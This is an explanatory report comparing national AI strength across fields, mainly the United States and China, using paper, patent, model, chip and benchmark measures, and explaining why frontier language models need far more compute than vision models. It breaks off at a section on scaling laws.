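# Uneven National Strength Across Fields of AI and the Role of Computing Power

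## Specialised AI, general-purpose AI and computing power

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers many kinds of software, from programs that recognise faces to chatbots that write essays and computer code, and a country that is strong in one kind may be weak in another. China, for example, is strong in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video. Between 2019 and 2024, authors at Chinese organisations wrote or co-wrote 35% of the world's English-language articles on the subject, while the American share was 11%. Both figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University. The United States is ahead in computing hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a November study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres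 has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The two figures are compatible because a university group can do good work on face recognition with a modest number of chips, while the companies that build the most capable chatbots need tens or hundreds of thousands.

### Fields and systems

A field of AI is a body of research and software that deals with one kind of data or problem. Computer vision works with images, natural language processing with written text, and speech research with recorded sound. Robotics deals with controlling machines that move. AI for biology includes problems such as predicting the shape a protein folds into.

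The boundaries between fields are partly a matter of convention. A program that writes captions for photographs, for example, involves both vision and language and could be counted under either. ETO assigns articles to fields with statistical models, but many articles have no objectively correct field, according to ETO's *Documentation*, so its totals are estimates. Other organisations draw the boundaries differently. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, started with the Australian government's 2022 list of critical technologies, according to ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025). It now tracks 74 technologies, most of them outside AI.

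The way analysts divide AI can change which country appears to be ahead. *Patent Landscape for Computer Vision*, published in 2020 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the United States had more of the most-cited 1% of AI publications than China when papers on vision were excluded, a lead that the total for all AI did not show.

AI systems differ in breadth as well as in subject. A specialised system, such as a face recogniser, does one kind of task. Its developer trains it on many photographs until it can turn any picture of a face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person. To compare two faces, the software measures how far apart their lists are and reports a match if the distance is below a set limit. *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two uses.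 In one-to-one matching, a phone checks that the face in front of it is its owner's, or a customs officer compares a traveller with a passport. In one-to-many search, a surveillance system compares each face in a crowd with a list of flagged people. The same software cannot translate a sentence or tell whether the person in the picture is holding an umbrella.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to prepare, describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that "can perform a wide variety of tasks". The usual example is a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Because so much human work involves text, one such model can draft a letter, find a fault in a program and explain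 a contract. Many current models also accept images, so they can answer the question about the umbrella.

That overlap is a reason to distinguish fields of AI from types of system. Computer vision covers both face recognisers and the part of a chatbot that interprets pictures. A country's strength in vision research might therefore help it with both specialised and general-purpose systems, or only with specialised ones.

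A frontier system is a general-purpose system at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. Even the world's best face recogniser is not a frontier system, because it is not general-purpose. Because the definition depends on the date, a model can drop out of the category within months without getting any worse. In November 2026 two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, topped Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to its *Publications* page.

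### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition, on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is a total number of FLOP. The speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second. Dividing one by the other gives the time the job takes, with an allowance for the fact that chips spend much of their time waiting for data:

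chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula of this kind to estimate the cost of training compute. The H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, has a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the number format they assume, and they expect the main phase of training to reach 15% to 35% of that peak. At 25%, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours, or about 47 days on 10,000 chips. At the rental prices they assume, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run costs between $17 million and $34 million.

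The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models, and it places extra duties on the developer, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* on such models sets out. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can also generate language, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images does not count as general-purpose however much compute went into it, as the law firm Freshfields points out, and a smaller model that performs many tasks competently may count. Compute is a useful first indication because regulators can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, but the classification ultimately depends on what the model can do.

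Developers use compute both to train AI models and to run them. Training gradually adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, using a vast set of examples. Running the trained model is called inference. A face recogniser performs inference whenever a traveller looks into the camera at a border gate. A language model performs it for each piece of a reply, so the compute needed grows with the number of users and the length of the answers.

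The third use is experiments, which are easy to overlook from outside. Before a large training run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. They put the share at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. These estimates cover only three companies and measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation.

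Inference is also expensive. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and about $2.7 billion on inference. A developer short of chips has to train a smaller model, try fewer ideas, or serve fewer customers. The size of a single training run, the figure outsiders quote most often, leaves out most of what a company needs to stay at the frontier.

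### Why AI chips are the scarce input

AI chips carry out many operations at once. Ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic, but far too slowly. Few companies can make AI chips, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the supply chain. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design chips. Most of them use TSMC, which manufactures nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the fast memory that the chips need. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, which use extreme ultraviolet light.

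Output can rise only as fast as the slowest of these steps. The computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, but the heads of most large AI companies still say they want more chips than they can buy. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that four large companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's supply of the specialised memory in 2025, by value, and a similar share of the supply of the main type of packaging that joins memory and processor.

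A chip can be used in only one data centre at a time, whereas anyone can read a published method and copying a dataset costs very little. Stockpiling chips helps for a while, but Epoch AI estimates that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears about four years after the chip's release, because newer chips do the same work for less money and electricity. A country that wants to build frontier systems therefore needs a steady supply of new chips.

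Obtaining computing power from abroad can also require a foreign government's permission. Export controls require companies to obtain a government licence before selling certain goods or services to buyers in another country. The United States has applied them broadly to advanced AI chips for China since October 2022. It and several allies also control exports of chipmaking machines and some chip components.

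### Four meanings of leading

A country that "leads" in AI may produce the most research, build the best system, use AI most widely, or control the inputs on which everyone depends. People often confuse these claims. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), AI policy researcher Lennart Heim similarly distinguishes between the races that companies and governments might be in, which include spreading AI through the economy, building robots, and creating a machine with human-like general intelligence. Heim thinks the United States is ahead on most measures, but adds that the data for the best measures is not available.

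Research is the easiest part of a country's AI strength to count. According to ETO's figures, China's share of articles is higher in vision than in AI as a whole, so vision is a speciality and not just a reflection of the country's size. ASPI reports that, of the 74 technologies it tracks, China produced more highly cited papers than any other country in 69 in 2021 to 2025, now including natural language processing. Yet the top language models are American. ASPI treats such counts as a measure of effort and an indicator of a country's future level of technology, not its present one. ETO also warns against using publications alone to decide who is ahead, partly because companies and armed forces leave much of their research unpublished.

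Tests, where they exist, can show which system is best. For face recognition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the algorithms that developers submit and compares their accuracy. In August 2026 a French company, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced top results in NIST's one-to-many test. The claim is the company's own, but it fits the earlier record, as the strongest entries in a previous round came from China, Japan and the Netherlands, among others. The country that publishes the most vision papers does not necessarily have the best face recognition system, and the ranking changes from one round to the next.

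How widely a country uses AI is separate from how good its best systems are. A city that fits an adequate face recogniser to every camera gets more use from the technology than one that keeps an excellent one in a laboratory. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers want above all to put AI to work and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. If so, a ranking of frontier models measures China against a goal that its government has not prioritised, though Chinese companies may well have goals of their own. The historian Chris Miller, whom Ostrovsky also interviewed, prefers to measure deployment by revenue, since people pay for what they find useful, but revenue misses software that people use for free.

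Control of the inputs is spread across several countries. The United States designs most of the chips and can restrict their sale, but it relies on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands. China has an advantage in energy, which Miller considers the input where the United States is least competitive, and many of the world's top AI researchers come from China. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so a count of who owns the chips can differ a good deal from a count of who trains models on them.

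### The questions

If "leading" has four meanings, we need to know which measures capture each one and how reliable the numbers are. We also need to know why a language model needs so much more compute than a face recogniser, how China became so strong in vision, and how it came to be short of chips.

The effect of the chip shortage is also uncertain. Developers can find ways to train good models with less compute, or train them on the outputs of stronger models, and skill in one field may or may not carry over to another. A country with few chips can stay close to the frontier if these substitutes work well, but otherwise the gap in hardware will lead to a lasting gap in capability.

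Specialised and general-purpose AI can create risks in different places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, which originate with the few companies that have enough compute to work there. Facial recognition used by police can do harm without any frontier system, even in a country with no large data centre. Specialised systems cross borders through exports, and general-purpose systems through published models and online services, so a country can face risks from a technology in which it does not lead in any of the four senses.

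## How national strength in AI is measured

Most comparisons of countries in AI count papers, patents, researchers, models or chips. These figures come out every year and are easy to compare, but each leaves a good deal out, and two reasonable counts can put different countries first. Test scores and figures on how widely people use AI come closer to what most readers want to know, but they are harder to get.

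### Papers and citations

To count a country's AI papers, analysts start with a large database of publications, pick out the ones about AI, and assign each to the countries where its authors' employers are based, whatever the authors' nationalities. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) gives full credit to every country involved, so an article with one author working in Texas and another in Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. By this count, Chinese organisations contributed to 25% of the world's English-language AI articles between 2019 and 2024, American organisations to 14%, and Indian organisations to 10%.

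The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts China's share of AI papers at only 17.8% for 2024. Missing data may explain much of the difference, because 39% of that year's papers in Stanford's database had no known country. Excluding those papers would raise China's share to about 29%. Both organisations also count only English-language papers. Chinese researchers often publish in Chinese, and ETO has lost most of its access to Chinese-language data, so its figures probably understate China's output. CSET's database includes a major Chinese-language collection, and CSET warns that its totals can therefore differ from those of other sources.

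Since many papers have little influence, analysts also count citations. According to ETO, China accounts for 33% of the AI articles in the top 10% by citations for their year, and the United States for 24%. But the United States leads among the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024. American organisations contributed to 46 of them and Chinese organisations to 41, according to Stanford HAI. The figures for 2021 were 64 and 33, so China has been catching up there too. With only 100 publications on the list, a few can change the result, and the list can still change as citations build up.

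Papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers complicate the comparison. CSET found that in 2021, 28% of highly cited American AI papers and about 17% of highly cited Chinese ones were collaborations between the two countries. Under full credit, each of those papers counts for both countries, whereas ASPI divides the credit for a paper among its authors. When CSET compared its results for 2018 to 2022 with ASPI's, ASPI had China ahead in highly cited machine-learning papers and the two countries about level in language, while CSET had the United States ahead in both. The two organisations also used different databases, citation cut-offs and ways of finding relevant papers, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the credit rule.

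Acceptance at a top conference is an earlier sign of a paper's quality than citations, which take time to accumulate. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at a few conferences where reviewers reject most submissions. However, a count of accepted papers covers only the subjects those conferences favour. Counts of submissions are weaker evidence because anyone can submit.

### Comparing fields

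A large country will have a large share of almost everything. To see where it is relatively strong, analysts can use a specialisation index:

specialisation index = country's share of world output in one field ÷ country's share of world output in all AI

An index above 1 means the country does more in that field than its overall size in AI would suggest. The table shows the index calculated from ETO's article shares for 2019 to 2024. The figures for autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, and for AI in medicine come from ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

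| Field | China's share | China's index | US share | US index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 25% | 1.00 | 14% | 1.00 |
| Computer vision | 35% | 1.40 | 11% | 0.79 |
| Language | 18% | 0.72 | 15% | 1.07 |
| Autonomy | 19% | 0.76 | 18% | 1.29 |
| AI in medicine | 15% | 0.60 | 21% | 1.50 |

China clearly specialises in vision. The American index for language is too close to 1 to be strong evidence of a speciality, and on these numbers the United States specialises in medicine instead. Counting only the most-cited 10% of articles hardly changes the pattern. China then scores 1.33 in vision and 0.61 in language, while the United States scores 0.83 in vision and 1.08 in language.

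A country can have a low index in a field without being behind in it. China's index for language is only 0.72, yet it published more language articles than the United States did. Among the most-cited language articles, the United States leads with 26%, compared with ETO's figure of 20% for China. A high index in one field also lowers the average across the others. Vision accounts for 44% of China's AI articles, compared with about 31% worldwide, so China's average index across all other fields must be below 1, regardless of the quality of the work.

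In September 2020, CSET reported that the United States led in the top 1% of AI papers once vision was removed. In later work, CSET found that China overtook the United States in the top 10% of AI papers in 2016, but did not repeat the calculation without vision. Newer data from ETO allow a rough version of it. For 2019 to 2024, China has 59,577 articles in the most-cited 10% of AI and the United States has 43,026, a Chinese lead of 38%. Subtracting the most-cited vision articles, 25,365 for China and 11,242 for the United States, leaves about 34,200 and 31,800, a lead of 8%. The subtraction is inexact because ETO selects the top 10% separately in each field, and the result may well differ at the top 1%. Still, vision accounts for most of China's lead, and the United States can no longer be assumed to lead in the rest of AI.

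Countries also focus on different subjects within each field. Using data up to 2019, CSET grouped papers by their citation links and found that China's most influential work was concentrated in general vision research and in applications to surveillance and industry, while American work was concentrated in new deep-learning methods, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

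In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, made an early field-by-field comparison of the United States and China based on his own judgement. He divided AI into four waves and split 100 points between the two countries in each. He split the points evenly for internet AI, such as recommendation systems. He gave the United States a lead of 90 to 10 in both business AI and autonomous AI, and China a lead of 60 to 40 in perception AI, which covers vision and speech. He predicted that China's lead in perception AI would grow to 80 to 20 in five years. His scores covered products and markets as well as research, which paper counts cannot do, but nobody else could check or reproduce them. His scheme also had no category for general-purpose systems, the area that now gets the most attention.

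### Patents and researchers

Patents show what an organisation thought worth protecting. China accounted for 74% of the 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States for 12%, according to Stanford HAI. But American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese ones 30%. About 44% of Chinese AI patents had no citations ten years after publication, compared with 19% of American ones. These figures do not show which country's inventions are better, since applicants tend to cite patents from their own country and the rules for granting patents vary.

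Chinese universities patent much more than American ones. Among the 100 organisations with the most computer vision patents in each country between 2000 and 2019, CSET counted 65 universities in China and three in the United States. A Chinese patent is therefore more likely than an American one to record academic research, which may never become a product.

The specialisation index can also be calculated for patents. Vision made up 37% of Chinese AI patents in that period, 23% of American ones and 27% of all countries' combined, so the index is 1.37 for China and 0.85 for the United States. These results are close to those from articles, so China's speciality in vision is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset. The speciality may have weakened since then. *AI Patents in the United States and China*, which covers patents granted up to 2023, reports that the two countries' mixes of subfields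 have broadly converged.

Counts of researchers depend heavily on who qualifies. According to Computer Weekly's *China lags US in computer vision*, a 2020 report by the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, counted 2,219 computer vision scholars in the United States and 190 in China, fewer than in Britain, Germany or Canada. Yet the same report credited China with 39% of the papers submitted that year to the Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition conference, one of the field's main meetings. It is difficult to see how 190 people could have written them, so the definition of a scholar must have been narrow. China would rank fifth at best by number of scholars, but at or near the top by conference submissions.

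The newspaper also reported that the United States led in vision patents. In the same year, CSET counted 14,545 Chinese vision patents and applications for 2019 and 10,713 American ones. Both accounts may be right, because the United States started patenting earlier and could have had more in total while China was adding more each year.

Counts of AI talent still differ on which country has the most. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reports on a study that found 30,000 AI researchers in China, far more than in its nearest rivals. Stanford HAI, which counts developers as well as researchers, says the United States has more AI talent than any other country.

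### Models and chips

Counting models measures technology more directly than counting papers. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, and its staff choose by hand those that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI used the list to count 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. It assigns each model to a country based on the authors' institutions, as with papers.

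Epoch's count of notable models gives a frontier system the same weight as a small model with a popular paper, and it favours companies that release models frequently. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, but these totals are of little use in judging which company's best model was better. Epoch's selection may also favour work that its staff find easy to follow.

Analysts measure a country's computing power by adding up its chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert each kind into H100-equivalents, so a chip with half the H100's computing capacity counts as half an H100. Stanford HAI gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, with Nvidia supplying over 60%. The conversion is useful but crude. It does not measure how quickly chips can exchange data, which matters a great deal when thousands of them train one model together. It also does not show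 whether chips are scattered across many small sites, which makes them less useful for training than the same number in one place. A national total also depends on whether the analyst counts chips by where they are located, who owns them or who rents them.

The number of data centres is a worse measure of national strength in AI, because a modest building full of ordinary servers counts the same as Colossus 2. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

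### From test scores to months

Developers and researchers test general-purpose models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored problems. A single benchmark is a poor measure over several years because models eventually get nearly everything right, and their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one used in educational testing to compare pupils who sat different exams.

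The method gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, for how sharply scores rise as models improve. According to Epoch AI, these determine the score to expect:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. A computer searches for the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (α) that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores connect those tests.

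Epoch AI's scale of model capability has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It scores other models relative to these two, with a range of uncertainty. A country's capability lag is the time between the leading country first reaching a given score and that country reaching it. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

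New models arrive in jumps, so the size of the lag depends on how it is measured. Suppose the best American model scores 140 on 1 January and a new one scores 146 on 1 July. On 1 October, the first Chinese model to reach 140 scores 143. China has then reached 140 nine months late, but it has reached 143 only three months after an American model first passed that level. A straight line between the American scores reaches 143 on 1 April, which gives a lag of six months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers smooth trend lines of this kind, because comparing with the nearest American model above or below gives a lag that is too low or too high. Even with a trend line, a steady lag of seven months means a growing gap in what the models can do if the frontier speeds up.

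The measured gap between the United States and China also depends on the choice of test. The research group SPAR (2026) found that the gap varied nearly fivefold from one metric to another. It also found that developers' own reported scores averaged 5 percentage points higher than independent ones. This exaggeration did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies, so it should not bias the comparison much.

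A single scale also hides differences in skill, which is a serious limitation when measuring uneven national strength. A country whose models were excellent with images and mediocre at mathematics could get the same score as one with the opposite profile. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this by scoring each model on four abilities instead of one. A face recogniser does not appear on the single scale at all, because it cannot take most of the tests.

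### Adoption

Figures on AI use are the weakest of all, even though most of the economic benefit and much of the harm would come from use. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) considered including the percentage of businesses that use AI in Stanford's country ranking, but left it out because the surveys covered too few countries. Even in a good survey, "use" would be hard to define, since a firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot and a factory that uses AI to inspect every part by camera could both answer yes.

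Activity on software platforms is a partial substitute. Stanford HAI finds that in 2025 the United States had 32% of the AI projects with at least ten endorsements on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and China had 11%. Many Chinese developers use domestic sites instead, so the Chinese figure is probably too low. These figures also measure only what programmers share, so they can't show how many of a city's cameras use facial recognition.

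### Composite indices

A composite index combines many such measures into one score per country. The calculation has three steps, and Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a typical case. As Fattorini and colleagues explain, the first step is to put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

normalised score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The second step is to give each indicator a weight, and the third is to take the weighted average of the scores. Stanford does this twice, first to combine 42 indicators into eight groups such as research, economy and infrastructure, and then to combine the groups.

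A tiny index with real numbers shows how much depends on the weights. It uses only two indicators, ETO's count of AI articles for 2019 to 2024 and the notable models of 2025, and five countries. China has the most articles, so it gets 100 for them, and the United States gets 53. For models the United States gets 100 and China 59. France has the fewest articles of the five and shares last place for models, so it gets 0 for both, although it produced over 40,000 articles. The other four come out as follows:

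| Weights | China | United States | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 79.6 | 76.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Articles count double | 86.4 | 68.5 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Models count double | 72.8 | 84.2 | 6.0 | 2.9 |

With the same data, doubling the weight given to models puts the United States ahead of China, and doubling the weight given to articles puts the United Kingdom ahead of South Korea.

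Four senior members of Stanford HAI's team each proposed weights for its tool, which uses the median of the four as the default. Users can change these weights, which Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* says no other national AI index allows. For 2023, the default weights gave the United States a score of 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. The United States would stay first under many other weights, but the order further down could easily change.

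The choice of indicators can be as important as the weights. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures education by the number of AI degree programmes taught in English, which helps Britain and is a poor guide to how many engineers China or Japan trains. When a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool uses the median of all countries, which raises weak countries' scores and lowers strong ones'. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, November 2025) revised and shortened the list of indicators. The earlier edition had ranked Britain third and India fourth for 2023, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). The new edition ranked them sixth and seventh for the same year, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, which also reported India's jump to third place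 in 2024.

An index that uses other measures can produce a very different ranking. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), published as an opinion piece, puts China first, South Korea second and the United States tenth.

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own OECD.AI Index in February 2026. Its statisticians follow much the same steps: they harmonise the data, fill gaps, normalise, weight and add. The index has a narrower purpose, which is to track how far governments have followed the OECD's recommendations on AI. Its 28 indicators cover five areas: research investment, the wider conditions for AI, regulation, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. A country can therefore score highly by following those recommendations without being strong in AI. The index covers only OECD members, which excludes China.

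In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a framework that the US Government Accountability Office prepared for Congress in May, analysts first choose an outcome that policymakers care about, such as influence over global technical standards. They then pick indicators, analyse the data and develop policy options. GAO sorts the possible indicators into four groups (science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy) and separates those that help to cause an outcome from those that show progress towards it. Analysts still have to use judgement, but they must say what they are trying to measure before they see which country leads. For a question about surveillance, for example, the number of working cameras would matter more than the number of frontier models.

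### Uneven profiles elsewhere

Other countries' positions, like those of China and the United States, depend on the measure. The table below uses article counts from ETO, model and patent figures from Stanford HAI, and rankings from Stanford (for 2023, from the 2024 edition) and Fierce Network. A dash means that these lists contain no figure.

| Country | Vision as share of its AI articles | Notable models, 2025 | AI patents per 100,000 people, 2024 | Stanford rank | Fierce Network rank |
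|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44% | 30 | 7.0 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 24% | 50 | 4.7 | 1 | 10 |
| South Korea | 36% | 5 | 14.3 | 7 | 2 |
| Japan | 28% | – | 4.3 | 9 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 16 |
| France | 27% | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | – | – | – | 5 | 14 |

South Korea has the most AI patents per person and came third for notable models, though LG developed four of its five. Its articles lean towards computer vision. CSET's *Patents and Artificial Intelligence* found in 2020 that South Korea's patents leaned towards speech and Japan's towards control systems, the software that runs machinery. A country's universities can therefore specialise in a different field from its companies.

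Britain's profile is almost the reverse of South Korea's. It has few patents and only one notable model, but its research is influential. It produced 4% of the world's AI articles and 8% of the most-cited tenth. Japan produced 3% of the articles, but on average they were cited less than half as often as British ones. France's figures in the first three columns are similar to Britain's, but Stanford ranked it three places lower.

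Total counts make small countries hard to see. Neither Israel nor the United Arab Emirates appears in ETO's top ten for AI, vision or language articles, although Stanford ranked the Emirates fifth overall. Dividing by population makes small countries stand out. In the per-person version of Stanford's 2025 ranking, Luxembourg scores 46.84, Singapore 43.72 and the United States 27.29, according to Aigazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings*. Per-person scores are a fair measure of how much a country does for its size, but a bad guide to which countries can build a frontier system, because a large training run takes the same number of chips regardless of a country's population.

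## Why some fields of AI need far more computing power than others

The number of chips a training run takes depends mainly on what the developer wants the model to do. Training an object detector, a program that finds and labels things such as cars and people in a picture, can take less than three weeks on one modern chip. Training the largest language models takes months on more than 100,000 chips.

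### How language pulled away from vision

Before 2020, the largest language and vision models took similar amounts of computing power to train. In its comparison of language and vision models since 2010, Epoch AI puts the largest vision model of 2019, an image classifier called Noisy Student, at 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest language model of that year, Google's T5-11B, took 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 70 times as much as the largest vision model Epoch AI lists for that year.

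Epoch AI credits the transformer with the growth in computing power used to train language models, and finds that standalone vision models never caught up. The largest image-recognition model on its list, Google's ViT-22B from February 2023, took 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, less than GPT-3 had used almost three years earlier. GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month later, took about 110 times as much as ViT-22B.

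Most vision models are far smaller than ViT-22B. YOLOX-X, an object detector that the Chinese company Megvii published in 2021, took 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Meta's Segment Anything, a 2023 model that traces the outline of any object a user points to, took 7.8 × 10²¹. Grok 4, a general-purpose model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5.0 × 10²⁶. That is about 2,600 times as much as ViT-22B and 800,000 times as much as YOLOX-X.

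Only two later entries under vision used more training compute than ViT-22B: Meta's Movie Gen Video, which generates film clips, and LLaVA-OV-72B, which answers questions about pictures. Neither was built only to recognise images. LLaVA-OV-72B is built on Alibaba's language model Qwen2-72B, and Epoch AI gives the same figure for both, 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nearly all of that compute must have gone into learning language. Developers who want a very large model that can process images now usually add vision to a general-purpose model.

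Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though there is probably a larger one by now. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly an octillion operations (about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that pushed the frontier forward, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, replied in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Even 10²⁶ FLOP is over 500 times the compute of the vision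 model ViT-22B.

### From FLOP to chips

Fixing the length of the run turns the earlier formula for chip-hours into a number of chips:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 running at 40% of its peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. The last column of the table is each model's total divided by that number. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Parekh, and the others come from Epoch AI.

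| Model | What it does | Year | Training FLOP | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX-X | Detects objects | 2021 | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.2 |
| Segment Anything | Outlines objects | 2023 | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 2.5 |
| π0.5 | Controls robots | 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 20 |
| ViT-22B | Recognises images | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 62 |
| Galactica | Handles scientific text | 2022 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 100 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | Controls robots | 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 190 |
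| Movie Gen Video | Generates video | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 520 |
| GPT-4 | General-purpose | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,800 |
| Grok 4 | General-purpose | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 2026 | about 9 × 10²⁶ | 290,000 |

The 0.2 for YOLOX-X is equivalent to one chip running for 18 days, which would cost roughly $700 to $1,300 at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume. Training ViT-22B would cost $200,000 to $400,000, which a well-funded university group could afford. Training Grok 4 would cost between $530 million and $1.1 billion.

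A developer can use fewer chips and train for longer, up to a point. Training Grok 4 on 10,000 H100s would take four years, and the model would be long out of date by the end. On the 62 chips that are enough to train ViT-22B, it would take about 650 years.

Different assumptions could roughly double or halve these numbers. At 25% utilisation, Grok 4 would need 260,000 chips instead of 160,000. Denain and Wu expect utilisation of only 5% to 20% during reinforcement learning, when a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from their scores, because producing the attempts uses chips inefficiently. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post with cruder arithmetic, gives the H100 a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, which would instead halve the number of chips.

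### Scaling laws

Developers have been willing to pay for runs of this size because they can roughly predict the effect of more compute. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. The usual measure of error is loss, which for a language model reflects how badly it predicts the next piece of text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training.

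Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, give the version that came out of DeepMind's work on a language model called Chinchilla:

L = (A ÷ D)^α + (B ÷ N)^β + E

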